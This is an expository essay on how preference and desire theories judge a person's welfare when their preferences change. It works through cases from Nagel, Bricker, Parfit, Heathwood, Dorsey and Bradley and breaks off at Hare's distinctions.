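# Judging a Person's Welfare When Their Preferences Change

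## What it means for preferences to change, and why it is a problem for welfare

Welfare, or wellbeing, is how well a person's life goes for that person. A life can be good in other ways, so someone who gives away most of their income may live admirably but have low welfare. Many philosophers and economists think that a person's welfare depends, at least in part, on whether they get what they prefer. This view runs into difficulty because people's preferences change. Someone who wants adventure at twenty may want quiet at seventy, and the view alone does not determine which preferences to use in judging how well their life goes.

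### Welfare as getting what one wants

Preference theories of welfare have two main rivals. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Roger Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, gives a philosophical and a historical reason for the appeal of preference theories. The philosophical reason draws on Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life. Someone who wants to write a great novel wants to actually write it, but on the machine they would only seem to. The historical reason is that pleasure is hard to measure while choices can be observed, so economists came to treat welfare as the satisfaction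 of the preferences that people's choices reveal.

Letting people's own preferences set the standard for welfare also has a moral attraction. It fits well with the ideal of "anti-paternalist" welfare measurement that Thoma (2020) describes, on which economists should not impose their own idea of what is good for a person, and should override that person's view only for the sake of others. But the ideal assumes that a person has one view to defer to.

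The simplest preference theory counts only what a person wants now. Crisp's counterexample is an adolescent who is furious that his mother has kept him from a nightclub. He holds a gun to his head and wants to pull the trigger, but his life as a whole clearly would not go best if he did. So a preference theorist has to consider desires from the person's whole life, and say how to judge welfare when those desires conflict.

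A person's temporal wellbeing, how well off they are during a particular period, differs from their lifetime wellbeing, how good their life is for them as a whole. A good life can contain terrible years, and philosophers dispute whether lifetime wellbeing is just the sum of a person's wellbeing in each period. Some think that a life that begins badly and improves is better than one that begins well and gets worse, even if the totals are the same.

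### Rankings and strengths

A preference is a comparison. A woman who prefers a house by the sea to a flat in town ranks the house above the flat, but she may not like either. An attitude, in the sense used below, is a stance towards one thing. She can favour it or disfavour it, more or less strongly, or be neutral.

Suppose a person prefers a house by the sea to a flat, and the flat to staying where she is. An ordinal representation could assign these options 3, 2 and 1, or equally 100, 2 and 1, because the numbers record only their order. Economists worked with such rankings for much of the twentieth century, after Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure amounts of pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) covers this history and the method by which Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derived numbers that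 represent more than order.

Their method, which MacIntosh (2001) explains in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, uses gambles. The best outcome, the house by the sea, gets the value 1, and the worst, staying where she is, gets 0. The woman is then offered a choice between the flat for certain and a lottery in which she either wins the house or stays where she is. The flat's value is the chance of winning at which she no longer cares which she gets. If that chance is 0.9, the flat is nearly as good to her as the house. If it is 0.2, the flat is only slightly better than staying. Her ranking is the same in both cases, but the resulting scale, a numerical utility, also measures how large the gaps are between options.

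Lotteries measure the strength of the woman's preferences relative to one another at one time, but they do not show whether she wanted the sea more at sixty than she wants the town at eighty. The 0 and the 1 are stipulated, so if we repeat the procedure when she is eighty, her best outcome will again score 1 and her worst 0, whether she has become passionate or indifferent about where she lives. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, simply assumes that comparisons of strength across time make sense. He needs them because he thinks the weight of a preference should reflect its strength as well as how long the person had it. He concedes that no amount of data about a real person would be likely to single out one set of numbers for making these comparisons.

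### New information and new wants

Much of what looks like a change in preferences is a change in belief. Suppose the woman values life in the seaside town at 10 if the place is lively all year, at −5 if it empties every autumn, and staying put at 0. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, moving has an expected value of 2.5 (half of 10 less half of 5), so she prefers to move. Then a friend who lives there persuades her that the chance of the town being lively all year is only one in five. Moving now has an expected value of −2 (a fifth of 10 less four-fifths of 5), so she prefers to stay. Her preference between the two acts has reversed, though she values each outcome as she did before.

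Suppose instead that she learns nothing new about the town, but over the years comes to love empty beaches and dislike crowds. Her values themselves have changed. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, call such changes fundamental, and their opening example is a child who wanted to be a firefighter and grows up preferring to work as a tax accountant. They note that a philosopher might deny that fundamental changes occur and insist that only our information ever changes. This is hard to believe of every case. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, lists events after which people's attitudes shift, including becoming a parent, fighting in a war, religious conversion, the onset of Alzheimer's disease and growing old. All of these bring new information, but it would be odd to say that a convert, or a person with dementia, has merely learned some facts and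 otherwise wants what they always wanted.

This distinction matters for welfare. When the woman hears about the winters, her later judgment corrects her earlier one by a standard she already accepted, so the later one is clearly the one to trust. But when her tastes change, there may be no mistake in either judgment.

### The cases

The best-known example comes from Thomas Nagel's work of the 1970s, and Bykvist retells it. A young person prefers their adventurous life to the quiet, unassuming one they expect to lead when old. In old age, looking back, they prefer the quiet life. They prefer each period while living it, so it is unclear which is better for them.

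In Bricker's harsher example, a man sets himself various goals in his youth and attains every one. As he enters old age, he looks back on this with disgust and believes he wasted his youth on vain pursuits. Bricker is discussing prudence, by which he means acting to get what one wants, has wanted or will want over a whole life. The man's life was a success from start to finish by his youthful idea of the good, but grossly imprudent by the one he holds in old age. Bricker says an overall assessment has to take both verdicts into account.

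His case is awkward for a preference theory because every desire he had along the way was satisfied. If all that matters is whether desires are satisfied, his old age adds only one unsatisfied desire, the wish that he had spent his youth differently, and we have to decide how much that counts against decades of satisfied ones. Nagel's case does not raise the difficulty in this form, since the person there may look kindly on both periods and merely rank them differently at different ages.

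Nagel also raised a related objection about action. As MacIntosh reports it, if reasons come only from present desires, a person may have reason today to prepare for something they foresee having reason not to do when the time comes. MacIntosh replies that such conflicts are limited for a rational agent, because existing preferences constrain which new ones it is rational to acquire. Even if he is right, the welfare question remains, because aging, illness and falling in love can change people's preferences without regard to the ones they already have, and their lives still go well or badly.

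Both examples concern change over time within one life. Preferences can also differ between the lives that a person might lead. For example, someone may know that they will wish they were single if they marry, and wish they were married if they stay single. Bykvist treats these as separate problems, and they do differ. The young adventurer and the quiet pensioner both exist, one after the other, so both sets of preferences are actual, whereas only one of the married and single versions of a person will ever exist.

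### The attitude matrix

Bykvist lays out such cases in a table he calls an attitude matrix. The rows are the times at which the person has the attitudes, and the columns are the times the attitudes are about. His version of Nagel's case, with Y for youth and O for old age, looks like this.

| Attitudes at | towards Y | towards O |
|---|---|---|
| Y | 4 | 1 |
| O | 1 | 2 |

Positive numbers stand for favouring, negative numbers for disfavouring and zero for neutrality. Each row shows the person's outlook at one time. When young, the person favours youth to degree 4 and old age to degree 1, and so prefers youth. When old, they favour old age to degree 2 and youth to degree 1, and so prefer old age. Each column shows how the person views one period at different times. For example, they favour youth to degree 4 when young but only to degree 1 when old.

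The diagonal entries from top left to bottom right, 4 and 2, represent synchronic attitudes, which a person has during a period towards that same period. The other two entries represent diachronic attitudes, which a person has at one time towards another. These are the young person's view of their old age and the old person's view of their youth. Bykvist defends the view that only the synchronic attitudes matter for how well off a person is in each period.

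He intends the numbers to be ordinal, but comparable between rows as well as within them. So 4 against 2 means that the young person favours youth more strongly than the old person favours old age, but not twice as strongly. Nagel's story doesn't settle that comparison, because it requires only that the larger number in the top row fall under Y and the larger in the bottom row under O. If the 2 were a 9, the story would still hold, but the old person would favour old age more strongly than the young person favours youth. The case as usually told therefore leaves out how strong the preferences are, and which period looks better may depend on that.

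Bricker's man can be put in the same table. His column for youth might contain a 4 from the young man and a −4 from the old one. The story does not give his view of old age, so the entries in that column can stay blank. Bykvist leaves an entry blank when a person at one time cannot grasp what their life is like at another, as with a child who has no conception of adulthood.

Bykvist's framework is heavily idealised. He assumes that the periods are equally long, that the person has no internal conflicts at any one time, and that all the attitudes are equally informed, rational and autonomous. He also assumes that a person can form one overall attitude towards everything that happens in a period. Real people meet few of these conditions. Bykvist imposes them to remove other reasons for trusting one attitude over another, so that only the difference in time remains.

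### Desires that lapse with the wanting

Some apparent conflicts between present and later preferences are not real. Bricker imagines ordering dinner in a restaurant. He wants dessert after the meal, but the meal is huge and by the end he will no longer want it. His present and later selves need not disagree, because his desire may be conditional on its own persistence: he wants dessert later only if he still wants it then. Bricker takes this notion from Derek Parfit.

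The reasoning is clearer if we take preferences to be over complete ways things might go, including what the person will want. The diner will be full by the time dessert comes, so the choice when ordering is between getting dessert without wanting it and not getting it and not wanting it. If the diner wants dessert only if they will still want it when it comes, they already prefer to go without, as they will once they are full. Their earlier desire therefore gives no reason to serve the dessert.

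Many desires that rest on a taste are conditional on the taste lasting. A young climber who hopes to be climbing at seventy may mean "if I still enjoy it", in which case a contented, sedentary old age does not frustrate that hope. Ideals are different. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even if he becomes dishonest and lazy and comes to hate honesty and health. Losing these ideals would be part of what he now dreads, so their loss cannot cancel his present desire. The same is true of judgments about one's past. Bricker's old man does not soften his verdict on his youth, even though his younger self would have disputed it.

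A rough test is to ask the person now whether they would still want the thing to happen if they had stopped caring about it. The conflict is genuine if they say yes and disappears if they say no. The attitudes in Bykvist's matrix are all unconditional, meaning that they don't depend on the person continuing to hold them.

### Better-informed preferences

Preference theorists often answer awkward cases by idealising, which means appealing to what a person would want if fully informed. Crisp describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood and can now choose to stay or to work outside as a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what the other lives are like and prefers to stay, though he might be much better off outside. Idealising might seem to help when preferences change too, if a person's younger and older selves would agree once both knew enough and thought clearly.

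Bykvist replies that idealised preferences change too. He considers the economist John Harsanyi's account, on which a person's rational preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant empirical facts and reasoned soundly. What someone would care about under those conditions still depends on their psychological make-up, which changes over time. An adventurous twenty-year-old who knew every fact about old age might understand its pleasures perfectly and still want adventure. John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass illustrates a similar point, that knowing the facts does not determine what a person cares about. Idealising removes only the disagreements that come from ignorance, like the one about winters in the seaside town.

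A theorist could guarantee agreement by defining ideal preferences as those of someone who cares about the truly valuable things exactly as much as they are worth. Such preferences would never change. But the list of valuable things would then determine welfare by itself, which would make this an objective list theory. Bykvist asks why anyone should still call it attitude-sensitive when the attitudes make no difference.

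### Better for you then, worse for you now

One can also accept the disagreement and make welfare relative to times. The adventurous years are then better for the person relative to youth, and the quiet years are better relative to old age. When we ordinarily say that someone was well off in 1990 and badly off in 2020, we judge both periods by one standard, whereas this view ranks both periods by each of two standards.

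Bykvist objects that an answer relative to each set of preferences does not settle whether life is getting better or worse for the person. For Nagel's pensioner, the answer would be that life has become worse by the standard of youth and better by the standard of old age, which only repeats the original disagreement.

Relativity to a time is easier to accept in a theory of rational action than in a theory of welfare. MacIntosh holds that a value can justify an act only while the person has that value. This is at least intelligible, because a person always acts at a particular time, with the values they have then. When we assess a life or compare two periods of it, no moment has this special status. Bykvist calls the relative view's lack of a stable answer "a big drawback", though he does not claim that the view is incoherent. He looks for a standard that gives the same answer whenever the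 question is asked.

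## Whether preferences a person has given up still count

A standard that gives the same answer whenever the question is asked cannot favour a preference merely because the person has it now. So it needs a way to treat preferences the person has given up. Desire theories, on which welfare consists in getting what one wants, seem to count these on the same terms as current ones, which can have strange results. Philosophers usually discuss the problem in terms of desires, which are favourable attitudes towards one thing.

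### The argument from neutrality about time

The argument has two premises:

1. It is good for a person to have their desires satisfied and bad for them to have their desires frustrated.
2. When a person has a desire makes no difference in itself to how much its satisfaction is worth to them.

It follows that, other things being equal, satisfying a desire someone has dropped is as good for them as satisfying one they still have. If people have reason to do what is good for them, they have reason to do what they used to want.

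The first premise is the simplest form of the desire theory, as Heathwood sets it out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. He notes that most desire theorists also think satisfying a stronger desire is worth more, but that they disagree over whether it matters how long the person has the desire. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, finds it plausible that duration counts for strong desires. What someone wanted most for fifty years seems to matter more than what they wanted most for five minutes. He thinks the answer is unclear for weak desires. Anyone who adds up past, present and future desires needs some answer, because the sum will include preferences of very different durations, as *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* points out.

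The second premise is that it matters who has a desire but not when they have it. It comes from a familiar theory of rationality that Parfit calls the Self-interest Theory, on which each of us has most reason to do whatever would be best for us over our whole life. Its defenders hold that I may ignore other people's desires but not my own future ones. Parfit asks why I may ignore desires that are not mine but may not now ignore desires that are not mine now. The second premise is the defenders' natural reply, and it covers past desires as well as future ones.

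The argument also assumes that a desire can be satisfied after the person has lost it. Hedonists don't face this issue, because nothing I do today can improve the experiences I had last year. But I may still be able to bring about something I wanted last year. Parfit imagines working for fifty years to save Venice, only for a flood to destroy the city after his death. He thinks it defensible to say that his life went less well than people had believed, because his life's work was in vain. He thinks it is also defensible to deny this, but suspects that people who do are tacitly relying on hedonism.

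### Old desires that seem to have no claim

The philosopher Richard Brandt gives the example of a young boy who decides he would like to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. By fifty he no longer wants to go. It seems absurd to think that the boy's plan gives the man, or anyone organising his birthday, a reason to buy a ticket.

Perhaps the boy's desire was too slight to matter, or he soon forgot it. Heathwood (2005), in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, describes a case in which the desire lasts. Ellie, a teenage rock fan, wants live rock music at her fiftieth birthday party and goes on wanting it for decades. A month before the party she realises she no longer enjoys rock. She would love the party if the band played easy listening and be miserable if it played rock.

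Heathwood tests the simplest desire theory on this case. On that theory, the value of satisfying a desire is its duration multiplied by its average strength, and frustrating it is bad by the same amount. If Ellie wanted rock for 35 years with an average strength of 2, satisfying that desire is worth 70. If she then wants easy listening for one month with a strength of 10, satisfying that desire is worth 10 × 1/12, which is less than 1. She also wants not to be miserable at her own party, but with suitable numbers the old desire still outweighs her present ones, and the theory implies that her friends should book the rock band. Heathwood thinks it obvious that easy listening would be better for her.

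Much of the trouble in Ellie's case comes from counting how long a preference lasts. If we counted only strength, easy listening would come out ahead, 10 to 2. But that would not help with Parfit's would-be poet. Between the ages of 7 and 24, he wanted most of all to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. Now he has no desire to write poems, though he thinks poetry as worthwhile as ever. If past desires count fully, the strength of his old desire gives him a strong reason to write poems now. Parfit says most of us would find this hard to believe.

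In his other example, also about Venice, Parfit imagines that he has made regular payments to the Venice Preservation Fund for fifty years. Throughout that time, his two strongest desires have been that the city be saved and that he be one of its saviours. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about Venice. He has only a few years left to live, so if desires are weighed by both strength and duration, all his present and future desires together may weigh less than the two he has lost. A defender of the Self-interest Theory who counts past desires equally with present and future ones may then have to say that it would be irrational for him to stop paying, though he does not want to pay and never will again.

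On this argument, a dropped desire gives a reason, but other reasons can outweigh it. It is not absurd that the Venice donor has some reason to make one more payment, though it is much harder to believe that this reason outweighs everything he wants to do with the money. The roller-coaster example is more awkward for the argument, because the boy's wish seems to provide no reason at all.

### Old desires that seem to keep their claim

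Bricker's example suggests the opposite. A man's one lifelong passion has been to write a masterpiece and win posthumous fame. He finishes the book just as a deadly disease strikes him, and his last act is to choose whether to send it to a publisher. If he sends it, he will win his fame, and otherwise nobody will ever find the manuscript. He decides, "neither whimsically nor frenetically", as Bricker puts it, that he cares nothing about posthumous fame and would rather not publish.

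Intuitively, the author's decades of wanting still matter here. Bricker concludes that a theory of prudence neutral between times must take these earlier preferences into account, though he does not say that they must outweigh the later ones.

Brandt also describes a convinced sceptic who has wanted for most of his life not to have a priest called when he is dying. On his deathbed he weakens and asks for one. Some people would say that calling the priest betrays the man he was and would not be best for him. His earlier wish resembles an advance directive, a document in which a patient refuses treatment ahead of time. Cases like his have had their greatest practical influence in medicine.

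Both cases have features that could mislead us. The author's book is a masterpiece, so readers would lose something if it vanished, which is a reason to post it that has nothing to do with his welfare. If the manuscript were mediocre, we would be less inclined to post it, although his lifelong desire would be just as strong. Bricker rules out panic in the author's case, but fear may explain the sceptic's change of mind. If the sceptic had come to believe in God over several calm months, few people would want to keep the priest away, so we may side with his younger self only because we distrust his judgment as he is dying. The author's case is therefore the better evidence that past desires count, though the roller-coaster case is clearer evidence that they don't.

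### Were the old desires conditional?

The easiest way to handle the absurd cases is to say that the old desire no longer applies. People often want something only if they still want it when the time comes, like a diner who wants dessert only if still hungry.

Parfit explains why such desires are common. We often want something because we expect getting it to please us or missing it to distress us. Once the desire has gone, getting the thing will no longer please us, so it is natural for the desire to lapse. This explanation fits the boy well, since he presumably wants to ride a roller coaster at fifty because he expects to enjoy it.

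It also treats the author differently, as it should. Bricker imagines asking the young author whether an altered later self should decide what happens to his life's work, and thinks he would have answered "definitely not!" So the author's desire for fame was unconditional, and it still conflicts with his final desire.

But some of the absurd cases also involve unconditional desires. The young poet wanted to write no matter what he later came to want. Heathwood changes Ellie's story so that her desire is unconditional too. As a teenager she finds easy listening so repulsive that she asks for rock at her party even if she prefers easy listening by then. When the party comes, she does prefer easy listening, and her friends should still choose it. She can fairly say that she was foolish and dogmatic as a teenager, and ask them to give her what she wants now.

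Parfit has a good reply to the claim that every desire about the future is conditional on the person still having it. Someone who expects no afterlife can still want things to happen after their death, and this desire cannot depend on their still having it then, because they believe they will no longer exist. Unconditional desires can also be quite ordinary. Parfit describes talking to a stranger on a train and coming to want very much that she succeed in her ambitions. He knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will fade, but he wants her to succeed even if it happens after he has forgotten her.

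Conditionality therefore removes some of the absurd cases without losing the author, but it leaves the poet and the stubborn version of Ellie untouched.

### Counting only present and future desires

Another response is to ignore past desires altogether. Bricker describes this position, which he calls future-directed prudence, without adopting it. On this view, a person acts prudently by satisfying their present and future preferences. This gives the right result for the boy, Ellie, the poet and the Venice donor. But it also implies that the author clearly should not publish, since he no longer wants to and never will again.

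According to future-directed prudence, the author should, when he is young, weigh his lifelong desire for fame against the indifference he will feel at the end. On his last day, he should consider only the indifference. The desire for fame stops counting only because it is in the past. That may be acceptable in a rule for deciding what to do next, but it does not tell us how good the author's life was for him, because that question is not asked from any particular point in his life.

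Parfit uses this asymmetry against the Self-interest Theory. If its defenders count past desires, they must tell the former poet to write poems. If they ignore past desires because they are past, they have admitted that a desire's timing can matter. They then need a new explanation of why I must give equal weight to what I will want in thirty years but do not want now, since a desire might also lack force because it is not yet present. Parfit thinks they will struggle to find one.

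Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, doubts that defenders of the Self-interest Theory need an argument for counting future desires but not past ones. Like Parfit, he does not find the theory plausible, but he does not see why people who do should have to argue for giving rational importance to one relation and not another. Adams says that Parfit himself gives pain a rational importance that he would not give to the smell of eucalyptus, without arguing for the difference. Defenders of the theory could likewise find it obvious that future desires matter and past ones do not. This reply shows that Parfit has not refuted them, but defenders who use it give up the claim to be neutral about time, which was supposed to be the reason for caring about one's future.

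A theory can ignore past desires without favouring the present. Bykvist, who wrote *The Moral Relevance of Past Preferences* (2003), later defended counting only synchronic attitudes, those towards the period in which the person has them. Ellie's teenage desire about her fiftieth birthday is diachronic, so it does not count. Neither does any wish she forms at eighty about the music she should have had at fifty. The rule treats every moment alike, so no desire loses weight merely by becoming past. It therefore escapes Parfit's dilemma by rejecting the second premise in a new way, counting a desire only if the thing desired belongs to the same time.

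But on this view, the author's wish to be famous never counted, even when he was thirty and working hard for it. The fame he wanted would come after his death, and nobody has synchronic attitudes towards a period in which they do not exist. Many of the desires that shape a life concern the future in this way, including the desires to finish a book, to bring up children who flourish and to save Venice.

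Bruckner, in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, argues the opposite, that satisfying a desire the person no longer has does affect their wellbeing. On his view, satisfying the desire now improves the person's past wellbeing, so the beneficiary is, in a sense, the earlier self. This makes it easier to see how someone could benefit from something they no longer want. But moving the benefit into the past does not by itself rule out the rock band at Ellie's party. If rock music makes her teenage years go better in retrospect, and lifetime wellbeing is the sum of her wellbeing in every year, the total may still favour the band.

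A theory can ignore desires that a person has given up without ignoring the wishes of the dead. Luper's *Past Desires and the Dead* examines an argument that starts from Parfit's view that people need not act on desires they have stopped caring about, and concludes that events after our death cannot matter to us through our desires. Luper finds that the argument equivocates and does not commit Parfit to its conclusion. The former poet has stopped caring about writing poems, whereas someone who dies still hoping that Venice will survive never stopped caring about the city, although the hope ended when they died. The author stops caring about fame before he dies, so a theory that protects the wishes of the dead need not protect his wish for it.

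### Keeping only ideals and projects

Perhaps past desires count only if they rest on ideals or belong to long projects. The ones that still seem to count express what a person stood for or worked at, unlike a past taste for rock music or roller-coasters. But desires based on ideals and desires that belong to projects do not count in the same way.

Parfit considers a defender of the Self-interest Theory who says we can ignore any desire we lost by changing our mind about what is worth wanting. On this view, the last desires of the dead still count, because dying is not a change of mind. Parfit finds it plausible that a person can ignore a desire based on an ideal they now reject. If he is right, desires based on past ideals are among the easiest past desires to dismiss. The sceptic who sincerely converts no longer thinks that priests are frauds, so it is unclear why a wish that rested on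 that belief should bind him.

This defence also undermines the rest of the Self-interest Theory, because it applies equally to future ideals. Parfit borrows an example from Nagel of someone who values spontaneity, risk and strong emotions, but expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. Under the Self-interest Theory, he should weigh both sets of values equally, and so avoid signing petitions that might embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. Parfit thinks that someone who believes the later values are worthless cannot rationally give them equal weight, and must act on the values he now thinks justified.

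Parfit allows that people's judgment can improve or decay. If I believe that I will be wiser at sixty and know what I will think then, I have in effect already changed my mind. If I believe that I have lost my judgment, as he thinks many poets do when choosing poems for successive editions of their selected works, I should trust what I used to think. But then I still agree with my earlier view, even if I care less about it. The past ideal has authority because I now think it right, and the fact that I once held it adds nothing.

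Past desires have a stronger claim to count when they concern long-term projects. Dale Dorsey argues that no single rule about time applies to every kind of welfare good. For some goods, he thinks it is defensible to care more about the present and future than about the past, but for the success or failure of long-term projects, prudence requires equal concern for all three. His reason, roughly, is that projects need cooperation between a person's earlier and later selves. Someone writing a book today expects their future self to finish it, so they owe similar cooperation to the projects their past self left them.

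Dorsey's view handles the cases better than the other responses do. The boy's birthday plan and Ellie's taste in music are not projects, so they give no reason for action. The author's book is a project, and he can complete it by posting a parcel. The view also implies that the Venice donor has some reason to keep paying, which is tolerable if the reason is not decisive.

The poet is a harder case because his desire to write lasted seventeen years, which makes it sound like a long-term project. If it was one, the view implies that he should write poems, and the absurd result returns. Dorsey's defender could say that a project requires more than an ambition, perhaps substantial work that would otherwise go to waste, as the author's would. But then the work already done explains more of the author's reason to publish than the past desire does. A second author who wrote an equally good book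 out of habit, without ever much wanting fame, might have nearly as strong a reason to publish.

The argument from cooperation also needs a limit. When I start a project, I can reasonably expect my future self not to abandon it out of laziness, but it is less clear that I can expect them to continue once they see no point in it. The author is in the second situation, because he has concluded that posthumous fame does not matter. If Parfit is right about changed ideals, the author can rationally ignore the desire that depended on the opposite view. So the two accounts disagree about the case that makes past desires look important.

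MacIntosh's theory may help explain the appeal of both. He holds that a rational agent should revise a value only when doing so serves that value's goal better than keeping it. While the author wanted fame, that desire would get the manuscript to a publisher, so by his own standards he had reason to keep it. But MacIntosh also holds that a value can justify an act only while the person has it, so the lost desire gives the author no reason to publish. On this account, losing the desire was a failure by the author's earlier standard, but acting on the change is rational by his present one.

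### Giving up the desire theory

According to Heathwood, Brandt defended a desire theory in 1979 but by 1982 had come to think that no version of it could deal satisfactorily with unstable desires. The cases above show why someone might conclude this. Counting all past desires implies that the fifty-year-old should ride the roller-coaster, counting none seems to let a single change of heart cancel a life's ambition, and the obvious compromises have counterexamples too.

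Rejecting the desire theory does not by itself explain the cases. Hedonism handles the first group easily, since the man would not enjoy the ride and the poet would not enjoy writing. It also implies that the priest's visit is good for the dying sceptic if it comforts him. But the author will experience nothing after his death, so hedonism implies that publication cannot benefit him. An objective list theory that includes achievement handles his case better, because publishing could complete an achievement whether or not he still wants it. For the same reason, it might imply that a talented former poet should go back to writing, which seemed hard to believe.

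Heathwood thinks the objection from changing desires succeeds against simple desire theories but points to a better one. He proposes that a person's good consists in subjective satisfaction, which requires them to perceive that they are getting what they want. On this view, Ellie's friends have no reason to book the rock band, because at fifty she has no desire for rock that she could perceive as satisfied. The author likewise gains nothing from fame he will never know about. Hedonism has the same implication, and Heathwood thinks the best desire theory is equivalent to hedonism.

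Moral theories that aim to satisfy everyone's preferences face the same difficulty, since they must decide whether to count preferences people have abandoned. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, considers the positions such a theory could reasonably take and argues that each creates new problems. He ends by sketching a pluralist approach, which gives up on explaining every case with one kind of value.

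## Which period of a life goes better

Deciding that a desire counts towards a person's welfare does not settle when the person benefits from it. People often want to compare periods of their lives. Bradley (2016), in *Well-Being at a Time*, gives the example of Ronald Reagan asking American voters in 1980 whether they were better off than four years before. With a theory that assessed only whole lives, we could not answer Reagan's question, or tell whether a life had improved or whether an event had harmed someone by leaving them worse off than before.

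Hedonists can easily say when a person's life goes well, since they think it goes well when the person feels pleasure. Desire theorists have more trouble, because a person may want something years before or after it happens. In *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, Dorsey (2011) imagines that in January 2010 he wants to climb Mount Everest in 2012. During 2011 he develops an aversion to the idea, and in 2012 circumstances force him to climb it anyway. If the climb benefits him at all, it might make either 2010 or 2012 go better for him, and neither answer is obviously right.

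### When a satisfied desire benefits someone

One natural view is that we benefit at the time we get what we wanted. Bradley calls this the time-of-object view and names H. E. Baber as a defender. It implies that the climb makes 2012 better for the reluctant climber. Dorsey objects that this view gives up the main reason for holding a desire theory. Desire theorists reject lists of objective goods because they think nothing can be good for a person who does not care about it, a requirement called the resonance constraint. Someone who accepts this constraint should not say that a person benefits from something at a time when they no longer care about it.

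The time-of-object view also allows people to benefit when they do not exist. If Bradley wants humans to visit Mars and they do so in 2400, the view implies that things will be going well for him then, centuries after his death. Baber accepts this kind of result, and holds that if a journal accepts a paper after its author has died, the author benefits at the moment of the decision.

Dorsey and Bruckner instead defend the time-of-desire view, on which a person benefits while they have the desire, even if what they want happens earlier or later. The climb makes 2010 better, along with any other time when the climber wanted to do it. The view respects the resonance constraint, since nobody benefits from something at a time when they don't want it.

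Bruckner uses desires that take time to satisfy to argue for the view. In an example that Bradley reports, Lenny wants a long kiss. If someone interrupts the kiss halfway, he was not getting the long kiss he wanted even during the first half. So what happens later can affect how well things are going for someone now. Throughout the day, Olivia wants to work all day, and she does, so she is already benefiting in the morning. Paul wants throughout the day to submit a paper by six o'clock, and he does. Bruckner thinks that he also benefits in the morning. Bradley replies that in the morning Olivia is already getting what she wants, whereas Paul is only going to get it.

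Bradley adds the case of a girl who wants to be an astronaut and grows up to be one. Nobody would say that her success gave her a wonderful childhood, or that failure would have given her a bad one.

Dorsey answers a similar objection, which Bradley had raised in an earlier book. Kate, a pianist, practises hard all September for a concert at the end of the month. If the concert's success makes early September good for her, it is hard to see how she sacrificed anything. Dorsey replies that she gave up many things she wanted, such as evenings with friends, whether or not early September was worse for her overall. Whether it was worse depends on whether she wanted those things more than she wanted the concert to go well. He thinks anyone who still objects because September felt like a slog is assuming that only experiences matter, which desire theorists deny.

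This is a good answer to the charge that the view leaves no room for sacrifice, but it is less convincing about the astronaut. The girl's success seems irrelevant to how well her childhood went because it had not happened yet, and a desire theorist can say so without claiming that only experiences matter.

The time-of-desire view also seems to give the friends of Ellie, the former rock fan, a reason to book the rock band for the sake of her teenage years. Dorsey replies that we may care more about our present and future welfare than about our past welfare. Suppose hedonism is true and a man can either read a book of knock-knock jokes himself or send it back in time to his twelve-year-old self, who would laugh harder. If he prefers to read it himself, his preference reflects a bias towards the future and is no evidence against hedonism. Ellie's friends can likewise ignore a benefit to her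 past. But like future-directed prudence, this reply applies only to decisions about what to do next, and the benefit still counts towards her life as a whole.

Heathwood proposes that a desire counts as satisfied only if the person still has it when the thing they want happens. On this concurrence view, neither the forced climb nor the rock music at Ellie's party benefits anyone. Bradley thinks this view is the best option for a desire theorist, though he considers one other nearly as good. He takes the astronaut case to support a stronger resonance constraint, on which something makes a time go well for a person only if it both happens and resonates with them at that time.

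Dorsey finds the restriction arbitrary. Desire theorists allow that a father can benefit from his children's successes even if he never learns of them. If it does not matter how far away an event happens, it is unclear why it should matter how much later it happens. Bradley answers that someone asking how things are going for them now can reasonably consider only what is happening now. We have no comparable notion of how well off a person is in a place.

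The concurrence view still has strange consequences. Much of what people want lies in the future, so a person could have an excellent life without a single good moment. To avoid this, Heathwood can say that nobody benefits from a desire satisfied after they have lost it, but then much of what people work for does them no good unless they still want it when it arrives. Bradley also imagines a baseball fan stranded in Antarctica who has lost track of the months. He wants the Yankees to win the World Series, and they win it in October. On the concurrence view, he benefits from this if it is now October but not if it is September or November, though he notices no difference. Bradley suspects that how well things are going for someone depends on enjoyment rather than on satisfied desires.

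Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, proposes a compromise that Bradley had mentioned but not defended at length. Choo argues that a desire about the past can benefit people while they have it, but a desire about the future cannot benefit them if they have lost it by the time it is fulfilled. For example, Helen takes up singing seriously at fifty and hopes that she sang well at university, though she did not care then how she sounded. At twenty-one, Gary wants to live in Japan, but he loses interest and is then posted there at thirty. Choo thinks that Helen benefits at fifty if she did sing well, and that Gary never benefits.

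These judgments rest on two principles. People benefit only while they have the relevant desire, and only once everything needed for the benefit has happened. The time-of-desire view violates the second principle because it lets the girl benefit before she becomes an astronaut. The concurrence view satisfies both, so Choo needs Helen's case to rule it out. Choo admits that not everyone shares these intuitions, and the one about Helen is less secure. She will never know how well she sang, so it is hard to be confident that her performance affects her welfare at fifty.

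### Hare's restriction

R. M. Hare reached a view close to the concurrence view while working out a theory of moral judgment. He held that to decide what ought to be done, we must give the preferences of everyone affected the same weight as our own, so he had to say which preferences to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes the distinctions he used in *Moral Thinking* (1981). A now-for-now preference is what a person wants now for the present. A then-for-then preference is what they will want later, for that later time. A now-for-then preference is what they want now for a later time, like the teenage Ellie's wish about her fiftieth birthday.

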